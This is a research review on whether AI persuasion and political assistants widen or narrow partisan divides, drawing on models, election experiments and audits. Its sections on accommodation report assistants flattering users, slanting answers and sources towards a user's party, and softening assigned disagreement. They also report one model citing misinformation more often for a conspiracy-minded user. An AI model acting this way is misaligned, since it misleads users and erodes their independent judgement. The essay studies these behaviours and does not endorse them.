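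It also isn't clear how much AI lowers k. Writing a message is now almost free, but k is the cost of changing people's minds. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will still see little political news even if AI use is widespread, and that lasting, large-scale change in public opinion will remain difficult. Judging by its title, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* supports this with a field result. If k is still around 100, the numerical example predicts a modest lock at 60%, not an evenly split public.

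The insurance motive and the lock both depend on changes in opinion lasting. An elite that moves support from 55% to 54% this year does so to save money next year, and it loses that saving if opinion drifts back. Similarly, if a locked-in majority of 60% fades to 57% before B takes office, B can overturn it at k = 100.

The elites also take turns in power on a fixed timetable, whatever the public thinks. In a real election, a government that reduced support for its own policy to 54% might lose office. If popular policies help a party win, both elites have an extra reason to build large majorities rather than split the public evenly.

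### Rivals who persuade at the same time

Kunievsky assumes that only the governing elite can move opinion, because it has much more influence than the opposition. This is plausible where a government controls broadcasting, but less so where an opposition party can buy the same AI as the government.

*Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) drops this assumption. In its model, a regime and an opposition leader both send propaganda to citizens deciding whether to challenge the regime. The opposition sends more when citizens have more precise private information about the regime's strength, because citizens in the model don't discount the manipulation. The model concerns regime survival and makes no direct prediction about polarisation, but it shows that a rival's effort can depend on what citizens already know as well as on the cost of persuasion.

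Tumu, Vasile and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Social Influence*, model a social network in which any number of persuaders act at once. Each uses a fixed budget of influence to try to pull the network's average opinion towards its own position. People repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions with the persuaders' messages, while the persuaders never change their minds. Over time, this wipes out people's original opinions.

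Consider two groups that start at 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale, with one persuader at 0 and another at 100. If both persuaders spread their budgets evenly across the network, everyone's opinion ends up at

100 × (budget of the persuader at 100) / (total budget)

With equal budgets, everyone ends up at 50 and the 40-point gap disappears. If the supporting persuader has 1.5 times its rival's budget, everyone ends up at 60. The larger budget therefore decides where people agree but doesn't divide them. Divisions can last if the persuaders concentrate on different people. Tumu and colleagues' solver spread influence fairly evenly across most of the network and used more on roughly the best-connected tenth of people, so rivals may often compete for the same influential people.

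This convergence comes largely from the assumption that people average what they hear. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, instead simulated networks of 30 people, each a language model with a persona, who read one another's posts and rewrote their own opinions. Over 25 rounds, one AI campaign argued for a claim and another argued against it, each with up to 250 messages.

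In networks of two communities with different starting opinions, the campaigns mainly reduced the differences between the communities and changed those within each community much less. This held for all three claims tested in such networks, including a contested one about whether economic growth can be fully separated from carbon emissions. But even without any campaign, the simulated populations lost 29–45% of the variation in their opinions. Nasim and Fay cite earlier research in which groups of language models converged more than groups of humans did, and they don't treat their results as predictions about real people.

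The result about timing may apply more widely. On the emissions claim, the supporting campaign gained 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1 when it spent its budget early and its opponent spent late, but only 0.03 when both spent late. The supporter did best by speaking when its opponent was quiet, while the opponent usually did best by speaking at the same time as the supporter. No pair of fixed schedules suited both. The overall benefit of avoiding the opponent's schedule was small enough to be due to chance on this claim, but it was clearer on a claim about vaccines. Kunievsky's elites can't choose when to speak, because they alternate in power and only the one in office can speak.

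### Power in the hands of AI suppliers

When two campaigns use the same AI, the company that supplies it may have more control over the result than either of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* distinguishes this from the more familiar worry that one side will have better technology. Even if every campaign has equal access to the best system, whoever builds and controls it gains leverage over all of them.

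Nasim and Fay's simulation contains an unplanned example. Its campaigns ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. When told to argue that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, Claude argued the opposite in 97% of its messages, so both campaigns were debunking the claim even though they had equal budgets and opposite instructions. When told to argue against the claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child deaths, Claude supported the claim in 58% of its messages.

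On the three contested claims, which are closer to ordinary political disputes, both campaigns argued their assigned side in at least 76% of messages. The refusals therefore mainly hindered false claims, which most people would welcome. But a campaign can't easily tell in advance which arguments its supplier's model will refuse to make. A developer could also favour one side of a tariff debate without any refusals, by making its model argue slightly less well for the other side, and the disadvantaged campaign might blame its own message.

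## Which way AI persuasion moves voters in experiments

Whether persuasive AI divides voters depends partly on how they respond to a case against their own view. They might move towards the persuader, or they might end up holding their original view more strongly. The argument that shared systems bring opinions closer holds only if people move towards what they hear. If opposing arguments strengthen their original views instead, even an audience that hears both sides will split further.

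In the earlier example, two groups are at 30 and 70, with one persuader on each side. The table shows the gap between the groups for each of three ways of responding.

| Who hears whom | Everyone moves 4 points | Opponents move 4, supporters 1 | Supporters move 4, opponents recoil by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears the same one persuader | 40 | 37 | 46 |
| Everyone hears both persuaders | 40 | 34 | 52 |
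| Each group hears only the other side | 32 | 32 | 44 |
| Each group hears only its own side | 48 | 42 | 48 |

If hearing the other side's arguments moves voters further from that side, the gap between opposing groups grows whichever side they hear, and it grows most when everyone hears both. If it doesn't, the gap grows only when each group hears its own side.

### Opponents and supporters in three elections

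*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, about two months before the 2024 vote, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). They rated it again after exchanging three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. The researchers told the AI to be respectful, keep to facts and fit its arguments to the participant's stated views.

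Voters moved towards a candidate they opposed after talking with an AI that supported that candidate. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of political advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. If every voter heard only the other side's AI, shifts of this size would bring the two camps 5.4 points closer together.

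According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, people who already supported the AI's candidate became only slightly more favourable. This resembles the middle column of the table, but the experiment's design may partly explain the small shift. Someone who starts at 95 out of 100 has little room to move up. Lin and colleagues also gave the AI different instructions for supporters and opponents, so the two groups did not hear quite the same arguments.

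Supporters who heard an AI argue for their own candidate became more likely to say they would vote. On a 100-point scale, stated likelihood of voting rose by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 points among Harris supporters. The effect was larger among people who weren't already certain to vote. A campaign could therefore gain votes by using such an AI only with its own supporters, even if their opinions hardly change.

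The effects on candidate preference were larger in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118) than in the United States. Waldron reports that opposition voters in both countries moved by about 10 points. Lin and colleagues report an average shift of roughly 5 points towards the candidate the AI backed across all participants, including those who already supported that candidate. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* suggests that Americans may have moved less because their campaign was longer and had more intense media coverage.

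*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the American effect remained a month later, which would shrink a shift of 3.9 points to about 1.3. Lin and colleagues found no clear evidence that the effect on candidate preference faded faster among people who followed election news closely, so other campaign coverage doesn't seem to have caused the fading. This much fading would weaken the motives of Kunievsky's elites, because those motives depend on changes in opinion lasting.

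### Less accurate claims for right-leaning candidates

In all three countries, AI that promoted a right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than AI that promoted a left-leaning one, although most claims were accurate. Lin and colleagues used an AI model to check thousands of statements, after validating its judgements against those of professional fact-checkers. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people gave similar results. Vargiu and Nai interpret the difference as an imbalance in what the models "know". Gordon Pennycook, a senior author of the study, says it matches earlier findings that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information.

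In Canada and Poland, the right-leaning AIs were at least as persuasive as the opposing AIs, despite being less accurate. In Canada, the AI for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, moved people 5.2 points, and the AI for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, moved them 4.6. In Poland, both sides' AIs moved people about 5.2 points. Facts, or claims that sounded like them, still mattered. When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, its effect fell by about half in Canada and by more in Poland.

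Voters apparently gave the less accurate case as much weight as the more accurate one. If voters heard only their own side's AI, those on the right would probably pick up more false beliefs than those on the left. The two groups could then disagree about more facts, even if their candidate preferences barely changed.

### When both parties move together

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) allows a closer comparison of how the two parties respond to the same chatbot. In its experiment, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats each used a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral, and nobody warned them that it might be biased. In one task, they used it to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that makes divorce harder. In another, they played a mayor dividing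 money among four public services and could revise their budget after discussing it with the chatbot.

On topics that liberals usually favour, the conservative chatbot reduced support by almost the same amount in both parties. In each party, it raised the odds of a more conservative shift about fourfold compared with the neutral chatbot. On topics that conservatives usually favour, the liberal chatbot also moved the two parties about equally. Some combinations of chatbot, party and topic had no detectable effect. For example, the conservative chatbot didn't increase Republicans' support for conservative topics, probably because they already supported them.

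The budgets show the movement more concretely. These are the average changes, in percentage points of the budget, when people used a chatbot with the opposite politics:

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

After using the other party's chatbot, Democrats moved about 8.4% of the budget out of education and welfare, and Republicans moved the same share into them. This would narrow the partisan gap in spending on those two services by almost 17 percentage points. The gap would widen if each party used its own chatbot, because chatbots that shared people's politics also changed their spending on all four services, relative to the neutral chatbot.

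If supporters of both parties use the same chatbot and their views shift equally in the same direction, national support for covenant marriage could rise without changing the gap between the parties. Such a shift could happen even if nobody is trying to persuade voters. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), responses from three language models consistently favoured Biden in discussions of the 2024 election with voters, whatever the voters' own politics.

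The evidence that the parties move in parallel is limited, though. Fisher and colleagues had only about 50 people for each combination of party and chatbot, and they analysed the parties separately instead of testing whether their responses differed. They could therefore have missed moderate differences between the parties.

In an experiment by Fisher and colleagues, about 54% of people who used a biased chatbot recognised that it was biased. There was no sign that this protected them from being persuaded, but the experiment was too small to rule out some benefit. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning before the conversation reduced persuasion, so people may need to expect a slant in order to resist it.

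### Chatbots built to moderate opinions

Some researchers have set AI to argue against each person's side. In Walter's first trial, 811 Americans rated their support for helping Ukraine from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). The trial excluded anyone who chose the midpoint, 4, which meant keeping support at its current level. GPT-4o then spent up to six minutes trying to move each participant to 4, using fact-checked arguments suited to the side they were on.

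The gap between liberals' and conservatives' average answers fell 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58, but did not change in the control group. Liberals and conservatives were about equally persuadable. Most people kept their original answer, so the average change reflects larger changes among a minority. A month later, Walter surveyed 70% of the participants again under a different researcher's name, so that they wouldn't connect the two surveys, and still found an effect.

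The control group also discussed Ukraine with a chatbot, but Walter had told this one to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions. The trial therefore compared a moderating persuader with something like a sycophantic assistant. Six minutes of validation didn't widen the gap between the parties, which is mild evidence that validation doesn't quickly entrench partisan views.

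Walter's second trial, with 838 people, was about immigration. Some participants talked to the AI, and some talked to another participant who would earn a $1 bonus for changing the first person's mind. The rest read the list of arguments that the AI and the human persuaders could use. Average opinions moved towards the middle in all three groups, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

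This result is harder to interpret because every group received arguments and Walter had again excluded people at the midpoint. Some people's answers vary slightly each time, regardless of what they have read. Someone who starts at 7 can only move in one direction, so this variation alone would produce some apparent moderation. Comparing the two chatbots in the first trial could separate this effect from persuasion, but the second trial allowed no such comparison.

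Hruschka and Appel's *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans in total. The researchers asked participants for their views on Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy, then had GPT-4o-mini argue against each person on the issue where their view was most extreme. One version of the chatbot was blunt, while another acknowledged the person's points, hedged its claims and asked questions. A control group instead talked about their experiences with firefighters.

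The blunt chatbot and the one that listened both moderated people's views by a little under 0.3 standard deviations compared with the control group, so politeness made no detectable difference to opinions. This conclusion relies on combining the two experiments, because the first found no clear differences in opinion change on its own.

### Whether anyone recoils

Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion before a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, including on people with strong views. Strong opponents who talked to an AI that argued for legalisation were about 15 points more supportive, on a 100-point scale, than strong opponents in a control group. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from 99 people. Strong supporters who heard the case against legalisation were about 6 points less supportive than their control group. Both groups moved towards the view they had rejected,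 even though people with extreme views should be the most likely to move further away from it. Psychedelics are less tied to party loyalty than Trump or immigration, which may have made people more willing to change their minds.

An average shift towards a persuader can also hide a few people who moved sharply away. Walter checked for this and found that people were no more likely to move further from the centre with the moderating chatbot than with the validating one. The validating chatbot may itself have pushed a few people outwards, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, the result agrees with Guess and Coppock's earlier experiments, in which opposing evidence did not strengthen people's original views.

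The clearest case of persuasion backfiring in these election experiments was in Poland. When the AI promoted the right-wing candidate Karol Nawrocki without using facts, his own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his rival, Rafał Trzaskowski. They may have expected a better case for Nawrocki than the AI gave them.

### Tailored messages and conversation

It is easy to assume that AI persuades because it can learn about each person and answer their objections. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested this with 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on the place of teachers' personal views in schools. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position in one of four ways:

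- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons to change

The first three methods had similar effects, and the interview was often the weakest, with no clear effect on immigration opinions. The researchers had expected the interview to be the strongest and the generic message the weakest. Across both topics, the typical shift was between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points between methods, so any benefit from tailoring or conversation was probably smaller than that.

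Other experiments had similar results. In Poland, removing personalisation did not clearly change how much the AI moved people. In Walter's second trial, reading a list of arguments was at least as persuasive as talking to the AI. Most of the persuasive effect seems to come from information, and a much larger British study also found that AI was more persuasive when it included more facts.

These results weaken the idea that an AI's knowledge of its users gives it unusual power to change their minds. They don't show whether personal assistants entrench opinions, because the AI tailored only its arguments, for a side the researchers had already picked. An assistant that also tailored which side it supported could have a much larger effect on the gap between parties. Argyle and colleagues also used only traits that people reported at the start of a survey, far less than an assistant might learn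 from months of conversation.

Conversation could also matter more outside an experiment. Walter's participants enjoyed talking to the AI more than reading the text. Enjoyment didn't predict whether they changed their minds, but everyone in that trial had a reason to finish, while a voter at home can stop reading a list of arguments after the first line.

### Feelings towards opponents

Changes in opinion did not reliably make people think better of the other side. Argyle and colleagues asked participants whether people who disagreed with them were reasonable and deserved respect. On immigration, participants moved closer to their opponents' positions, but their respect for them did not clearly increase. On schools, respect rose after both kinds of conversation, but in many of these the AI had argued for tolerance, so the increase may have come from that argument rather than from agreement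 on policy.

Lin and colleagues found that Americans who had heard the pro-Harris AI and those who had heard the pro-Trump AI felt almost the same about each party. On a 100-point scale, the two groups differed by 0.0 points in their feelings towards Democrats and 0.3 points in their feelings towards Republicans. This comparison would miss any change that both versions caused. For example, discussing politics politely with either version might have made people a little warmer towards both parties.

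In Walter's first trial, people became no warmer towards those who disagreed with them about Ukraine, but said they understood them better. In the second trial, people who talked to the AI became slightly more likely to say that opponents shared their moral values, by about 3 points out of 100. There was weaker evidence that they also felt warmer towards opponents. Both the human conversations and the written arguments reduced people's sense that they understood the other side.

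The way an AI argues affects people's feelings towards opponents more than their opinions. In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, people who had talked to the chatbot that listened felt warmer towards human opponents than the control group did, by 0.23 standard deviations, and warmer than people who had faced the blunt chatbot, by 0.55. The blunt chatbot therefore seems to have made people colder towards their opponents, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. It did not appear to worsen their ratings of opponents' character, such as how selfish or open-minded those opponents were.

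A blunt persuader might therefore bring people's opinions closer while making them like each other less, since people can accept an argument and still resent those who hold the view it supports.

The reverse can happen too. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) built an AI that promoted neither side and suggested better wording to one of two people discussing a divisive issue online. Both people became more willing to let opponents express and advocate their views, but neither side's policy positions changed. An AI built to reduce one kind of polarisation may therefore not reduce the other.

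### Money, letters and replies

There is much less evidence on behaviour, and it shows little effect. In Walter's second trial, participants could share a $1 bonus with someone who held the opposite view on immigration. They gave 20 to 25 cents on average, whether they had talked to the AI, talked to a person or read the text. Every participant received arguments, so the trial shows that the AI was no better than the alternatives at encouraging generosity, but not that it had no effect.

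In the first trial, people could copy a ready-made message about Ukraine to send to their member of Congress. More of those who had talked to the moderating chatbot chose the moderate message, but so few people copied a message that chance could explain the difference.

Hruschka and Appel found a similar difference between what people said and what they did. People who talked to the receptive chatbot said they were more willing to talk to a human opponent than people who talked to the blunt one. During the conversation, they also copied the chatbot's habits of acknowledging the other side's points and hedging its own. But when the researchers then asked them to reply to another participant's opinion on a different topic, they wrote no more receptively than anyone else.

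### Persuaders that participants did not choose

Random assignment lets these experiments show what happens when people hear an AI argue against them, but it also means that researchers, rather than participants, decided who would hear it. Participants had agreed to take part in a study, and those in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). David Rand, another senior author of that research, points out that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it, which Waldron calls "a high bar to clear".

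The experiments help us choose between the columns of the opening table, but they don't show which row voters will be in. If only 5% of each camp in the United States heard the other side's AI, the 5.4-point narrowing would shrink to about 0.3 points, even before any of the effect faded. The eight-week field experiment mentioned earlier gives some reason to expect low exposure.

Whether AI persuasion widens or narrows the gap between the two sides also depends on how many people hear from their own side and how many hear from the other. In the American experiment, opponents moved by about 2.7 points on average. If supporters moved by 1 point, which would fit the description of a slight effect, hearing the other side would narrow the gap more per person than hearing one's own side would widen it. But the gap would still grow if more than 2.7 times as many people heard their own side as heard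 the other.

Even this calculation assumes that people who choose an AI persuader respond to it the same way as people who are assigned one. People who seek out an AI that argues for the other side may be unusually open to changing their minds, or may just enjoy arguing. Researchers could test this by asking participants which AI they would prefer, then giving some of them their choice and assigning the rest at random. They could then compare how much an opposing AI moves people who would have chosen it with how much it moves people who wouldn't have.

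## Whether assistants change political answers to suit the user

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose which side the AI would argue. An ordinary assistant has no assigned side, so its answers can shift towards the user's views. Researchers call this accommodation. Strong accommodation would weaken the case that assistants make users' political views converge.

### The Princeton field audit

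The Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users and asked questions through their own accounts, so the answers could draw on whatever ChatGPT had stored about them. Most auditors question models through a programming interface, where the model has no history with a user. The project's audit ran from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections, in five states with competitive Senate races. The questions covered candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote.

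A browser extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer's slant from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). Each judge received all four answers together in random order, with no indication of which ones used memory.

Repeating the questions matters because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same. With only one answer per setting, any difference between them could be chance. Suppose the two answers without memory score −1 and 0, and the two with memory score 1 and 2. Answers from the same setting differ by 1 point, which must be random variation. Answers from different settings differ by 2 points on average, so memory accounts for the extra point.

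This calculation does not measure direction, so the researchers also measured whether answers moved towards the user's own party. In the example, the average score rises by 2 points, from −0.5 to 1.5, when memory is on. This is a move towards the user's party if she is a Republican and away from it if she is a Democrat.

After accounting for random variation, answers from different settings differed by much less: 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. If this shift was equal for both parties, it put a Democrat's and a Republican's answers about 0.2 standard deviations further apart, or less than a fifth of a point.

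The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with memory, which recommended the Democratic candidate. When an Ohio Republican asked whom to vote for on the basis of prescription drug costs, memory moved the answer from −1.5 to 0. Accommodating the user can therefore make an answer more balanced if the default answer leans towards the other party.

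Most of the slant seems to have come from what answers emphasised. Memory changed answers to questions about news the most. In its first account of the results, the Algorithms+Elections Project reported no substantial differences in tone or sources, although answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

The evidence that memory changes the slant of answers is stronger than the evidence that it favours the user's party. The latter only just passes the usual test for ruling out chance. The researchers describe the results as preliminary and say the numbers may change. They studied one product over four days, with volunteers willing to install an extension. The AI judges may have political biases, but a constant bias would affect all four answers equally and so would not change the comparison.

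The audit could also understate personalisation as a whole. The Algorithms+Elections Project notes that even with memory off, a chatbot often has access to a user's full name, approximate location and some usage data.

### When the assistant knows the user's politics

Researchers have found much larger shifts when they tell a model who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of questions. When the researchers added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," the share fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model.

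When the user was a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%. On the study's main measure of distance between sets of answers, the shift towards Republicans was eight times as large as the shift towards Democrats. The models already answered much like Democrats, so they had little room to move further left, and the difference doesn't necessarily mean that they favour conservative users. The models that leaned furthest left to begin with also moved furthest right for a conservative, which is consistent with this explanation, although a pattern among six models is weak evidence.

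Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models infer a certain kind of user from a bare survey question. When asked what the questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, even though the questioner had stated no identity. The models usually guessed that this person was a researcher, pollster or academic. Audits that find a left-wing slant may therefore partly measure how chatbots answer researchers, and a conservative voter may get quite different answers.

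People rarely announce their politics in this way. In Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users revealed their views through small talk, asked a political question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The experiment covered 7,500 conversations with six systems. It counted a reply that took no position as a refusal, even if the reply set out both sides. On abortion, four of the systems behaved in quite different ways:

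| System | Who got a direct answer | How the answer depended on the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Most users | It moved towards each user's side |
| Gemma 4 | Almost nobody | Too few answers to matter |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Strongly conservative users, 35% of the time, and almost nobody else | It did not move towards the user's side |
| Grok 4.3 | Some users | It moved towards conservatives, while liberals got centrist answers |

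An audit that reports only an assistant's average position could miss differences in how it answers different users. If GPT-5.5 gives liberals pro-choice answers and conservatives pro-life ones, its average may look as neutral as that of a system that refuses to answer.

Every system agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the ones that held back on abortion were able to accommodate users. Timoneda interprets their restraint as a policy, which a developer could change. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave firm answers to everyone, and Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. This fits the earlier argument that shared assistants are more likely to bring people together on facts than on values. But *AI Pandering* found that in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, ChatGPT and Grok expressed different levels of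 confidence in the same facts depending on the user's apparent ideology. Assistants may therefore accommodate users less when a question has a correct answer, but still do so to some extent.

An assistant that searches the web can also accommodate users through the sources it chooses. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five questions about the midterms. For each question, every model saw the same ten search results, with a similar number from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. Hagar inserted a short memory about the user and compared each answer with a matched one produced without it.

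When the models had a memory that the user was a Republican, the first three sources they cited shifted to the right, by as much as if one left-leaning source had been replaced with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. A memory that the user was a Democrat shifted the sources left by less than a third as much, and this smaller shift could be due to chance. As in Törnberg and Schimmel's study, the models already leaned left, so they had less room to move that way.

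Other memories had larger effects. When the memory named a publisher the user liked, that publisher appeared among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers out of every 100. When the memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54% of answers, up from 24%. OpenAI's models never cited such an article. An answer can cite an article in order to correct it, but the citation still puts the article in front of someone already inclined to believe it.

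### Why explicit cues have larger effects

ChatGPT may have no useful information about a user's politics. Someone who has used it for recipes and spreadsheets has probably revealed little about their political views, whereas the label "conservative Republican" implies views on hundreds of issues. Hagar's experiment offers some support for this explanation. College professors are among the most Democratic occupational groups in the United States and real estate brokers among the most Republican, but a memory that the user had either job made no clear difference to the sources cited.

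If so, the small Princeton average could hide large effects on a few people. Suppose memory reveals the party of one user in ten and moves that person's answers by a full standard deviation, and no one else's answers change. The average shift would be 0.10 standard deviations, the same as if every user's answers had moved by that amount. But the consequences would be different, because a small group would be getting strongly partisan answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project could check this by comparing people who often discuss politics with ChatGPT to people who never do.

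The effect probably also depends on how recently the user revealed their politics. Törnberg and Schimmel put the user's identity in the same message as the question, and Hagar put the memory immediately before the question. In ordinary use, a political remark from last spring may be one of many things ChatGPT remembers. A recent conversation can reveal a user's politics indirectly, since the simulated users in *AI Pandering* never stated their ideology and still got answers that moved towards their views.

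The audits also differed in how much they pushed the model to take a position. A model that has to choose an option on a survey question about gun laws must take one, and Timoneda's users kept pressing for one. But a model can answer a question about how tariffs have affected the country by listing effects, which gives it less opportunity to agree with the user.

The headline figures aren't directly comparable either. Törnberg and Schimmel counted the questions on which a model was closer to one party than the other, so a small move across the midpoint counts as much as a large one. The Princeton judges rated how strongly the answers were slanted.

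For these reasons, the Princeton audit is the better guide to what ChatGPT users currently see. The other audits are more useful for predicting what could happen as assistants learn more about their users' politics.

### What accommodation does to opinions

Audits measure assistants' answers, so they can't show whether users' views change. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with a total of 3,285 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design of each experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

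In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with a chatbot that was instructed to affirm their views, instructed to question them, or given no special instructions. A control group talked with the chatbot about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

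Conversations with the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable one had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and chose it when they had the option. They considered it unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. This directly demonstrates entrenchment, although researchers had told the sycophantic chatbot to agree. The chatbot without instructions is closer to what voters use, and it may have had little effect, judging by Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of what seems to be the same study.

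In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, some versions of a sycophantic chatbot gave facts that supported the participant's view, while others offered only validation. The one-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme and more certain, but people enjoyed the conversation mainly because of the validation.

This may explain why the validating chatbot in Walter's Ukraine trial didn't widen the gap between liberals and conservatives, if it offered more encouragement than evidence. This also makes the Princeton result a little more worrying than its size suggests, because the slant in that audit came mostly from what answers emphasised, which is closer to one-sided facts than to flattery. A developer could train a model to stop complimenting users without reducing this kind of slant.

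People and chatbots can also influence each other as they talk. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 Americans and gave each of them one of 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to argue against the participant's view for at least ten minutes. In one version, they also gave it the participant's background, related opinions and initial argument. A control group read a statement instead.

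| | Average change in the person's opinion | Average change in the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | None |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The study measured changes in either direction on a five-point scale. Talking to a chatbot had no detectable effect on people's positions beyond that of reading a statement. The chatbots' positions changed much more, and the distance between person and chatbot fell from about 3.5 points to 1.7. The chatbots usually moved closer to neutral without switching sides. The personalised chatbot's position changed more than the standard one's, but the groups were small enough that chance could explain the difference.

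Participants noticed that the chatbot's answers had shifted towards their own political views, but they greatly underestimated how much. They rated the personalised chatbot as no more sycophantic than the standard one.

A model should respond to a good argument, so giving ground isn't always sycophancy. But these chatbots were instructed to disagree, so a voter who asks an assistant to challenge her views may find that the challenge weakens within minutes. It would then be harder than it seems to hear both sides from a single assistant. The result may not apply to ordinary advice, however. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models and found that the effect of personalisation on a model's independence depends on its role.

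### Whether a small slant adds up

Even an unintended slant can influence readers. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment in which people read about history in either Wikipedia summaries or a chatbot's default summaries. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), opinions averaged 3.47 among those who read Wikipedia and 3.57 among those who read the chatbot's summaries. The difference is equivalent to 2.5 points on a 100-point scale.

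A voter who consults an assistant regularly would see many slanted answers, and their effects could build up. Let d be the effect of one answer and r the share of that effect that remains when the next answer arrives. After many answers, the total effect settles at

d / (1 − r)

Suppose each answer moves a user just 0.1 points towards their own side on a 100-point scale, and a third of the effect remains after a month, as in the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues. The totals then depend heavily on how often people ask:

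| How often each user asks | Shift towards own side | Increase in gap between two opposing users |
|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 0.15 points | 0.3 points |
| Once a week | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Every day | 2.8 points | 5.6 points |

The daily figure is probably too high, because the tenth answer making the same point is unlikely to have as much effect as the first. Few people ask about politics every day anyway.

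The calculation also assumes that people treat every agreeable answer as a further reason to hold their view. If they instead average it with their own opinion, as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seemed to, repetition has the opposite effect. Two users who start at 30 and 70 and keep getting answers of 49 and 51 will move closer together with each conversation, until they are about 2 points apart because of the slant in the answers.

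A slant as small as the one in the Princeton audit is therefore more likely to slow convergence than to push the parties apart. The most likely exceptions are people who often discuss politics with an assistant that has their views stored in memory. The slant may also grow for them, since every conversation adds to that memory.

Settling the question would take a study that randomly assigned people to keep memory on or off for several months in their own accounts. It would need to record the political answers people received as they appeared. As the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, researchers can't recover past answers later to study their effect on something like voting. The study would also need to track:

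- what the assistant had stored about each person's politics
- how often people asked about politics, and which other sources they used
- policy opinions, certainty and feelings towards the other party, before, during and after the trial
- changes of model, because Timoneda found that Grok 4.3 no longer accommodated liberals on abortion as Grok 3 had

Such a trial would have to be large. The Princeton audit could detect a small change with 160 people because it compared each person's answers with and without memory. A trial lasting months couldn't do this, because a person can't spend the same months both with and without memory. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in opinion between two groups, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each. Measuring opinions beforehand would reduce that number, perhaps by more than half.

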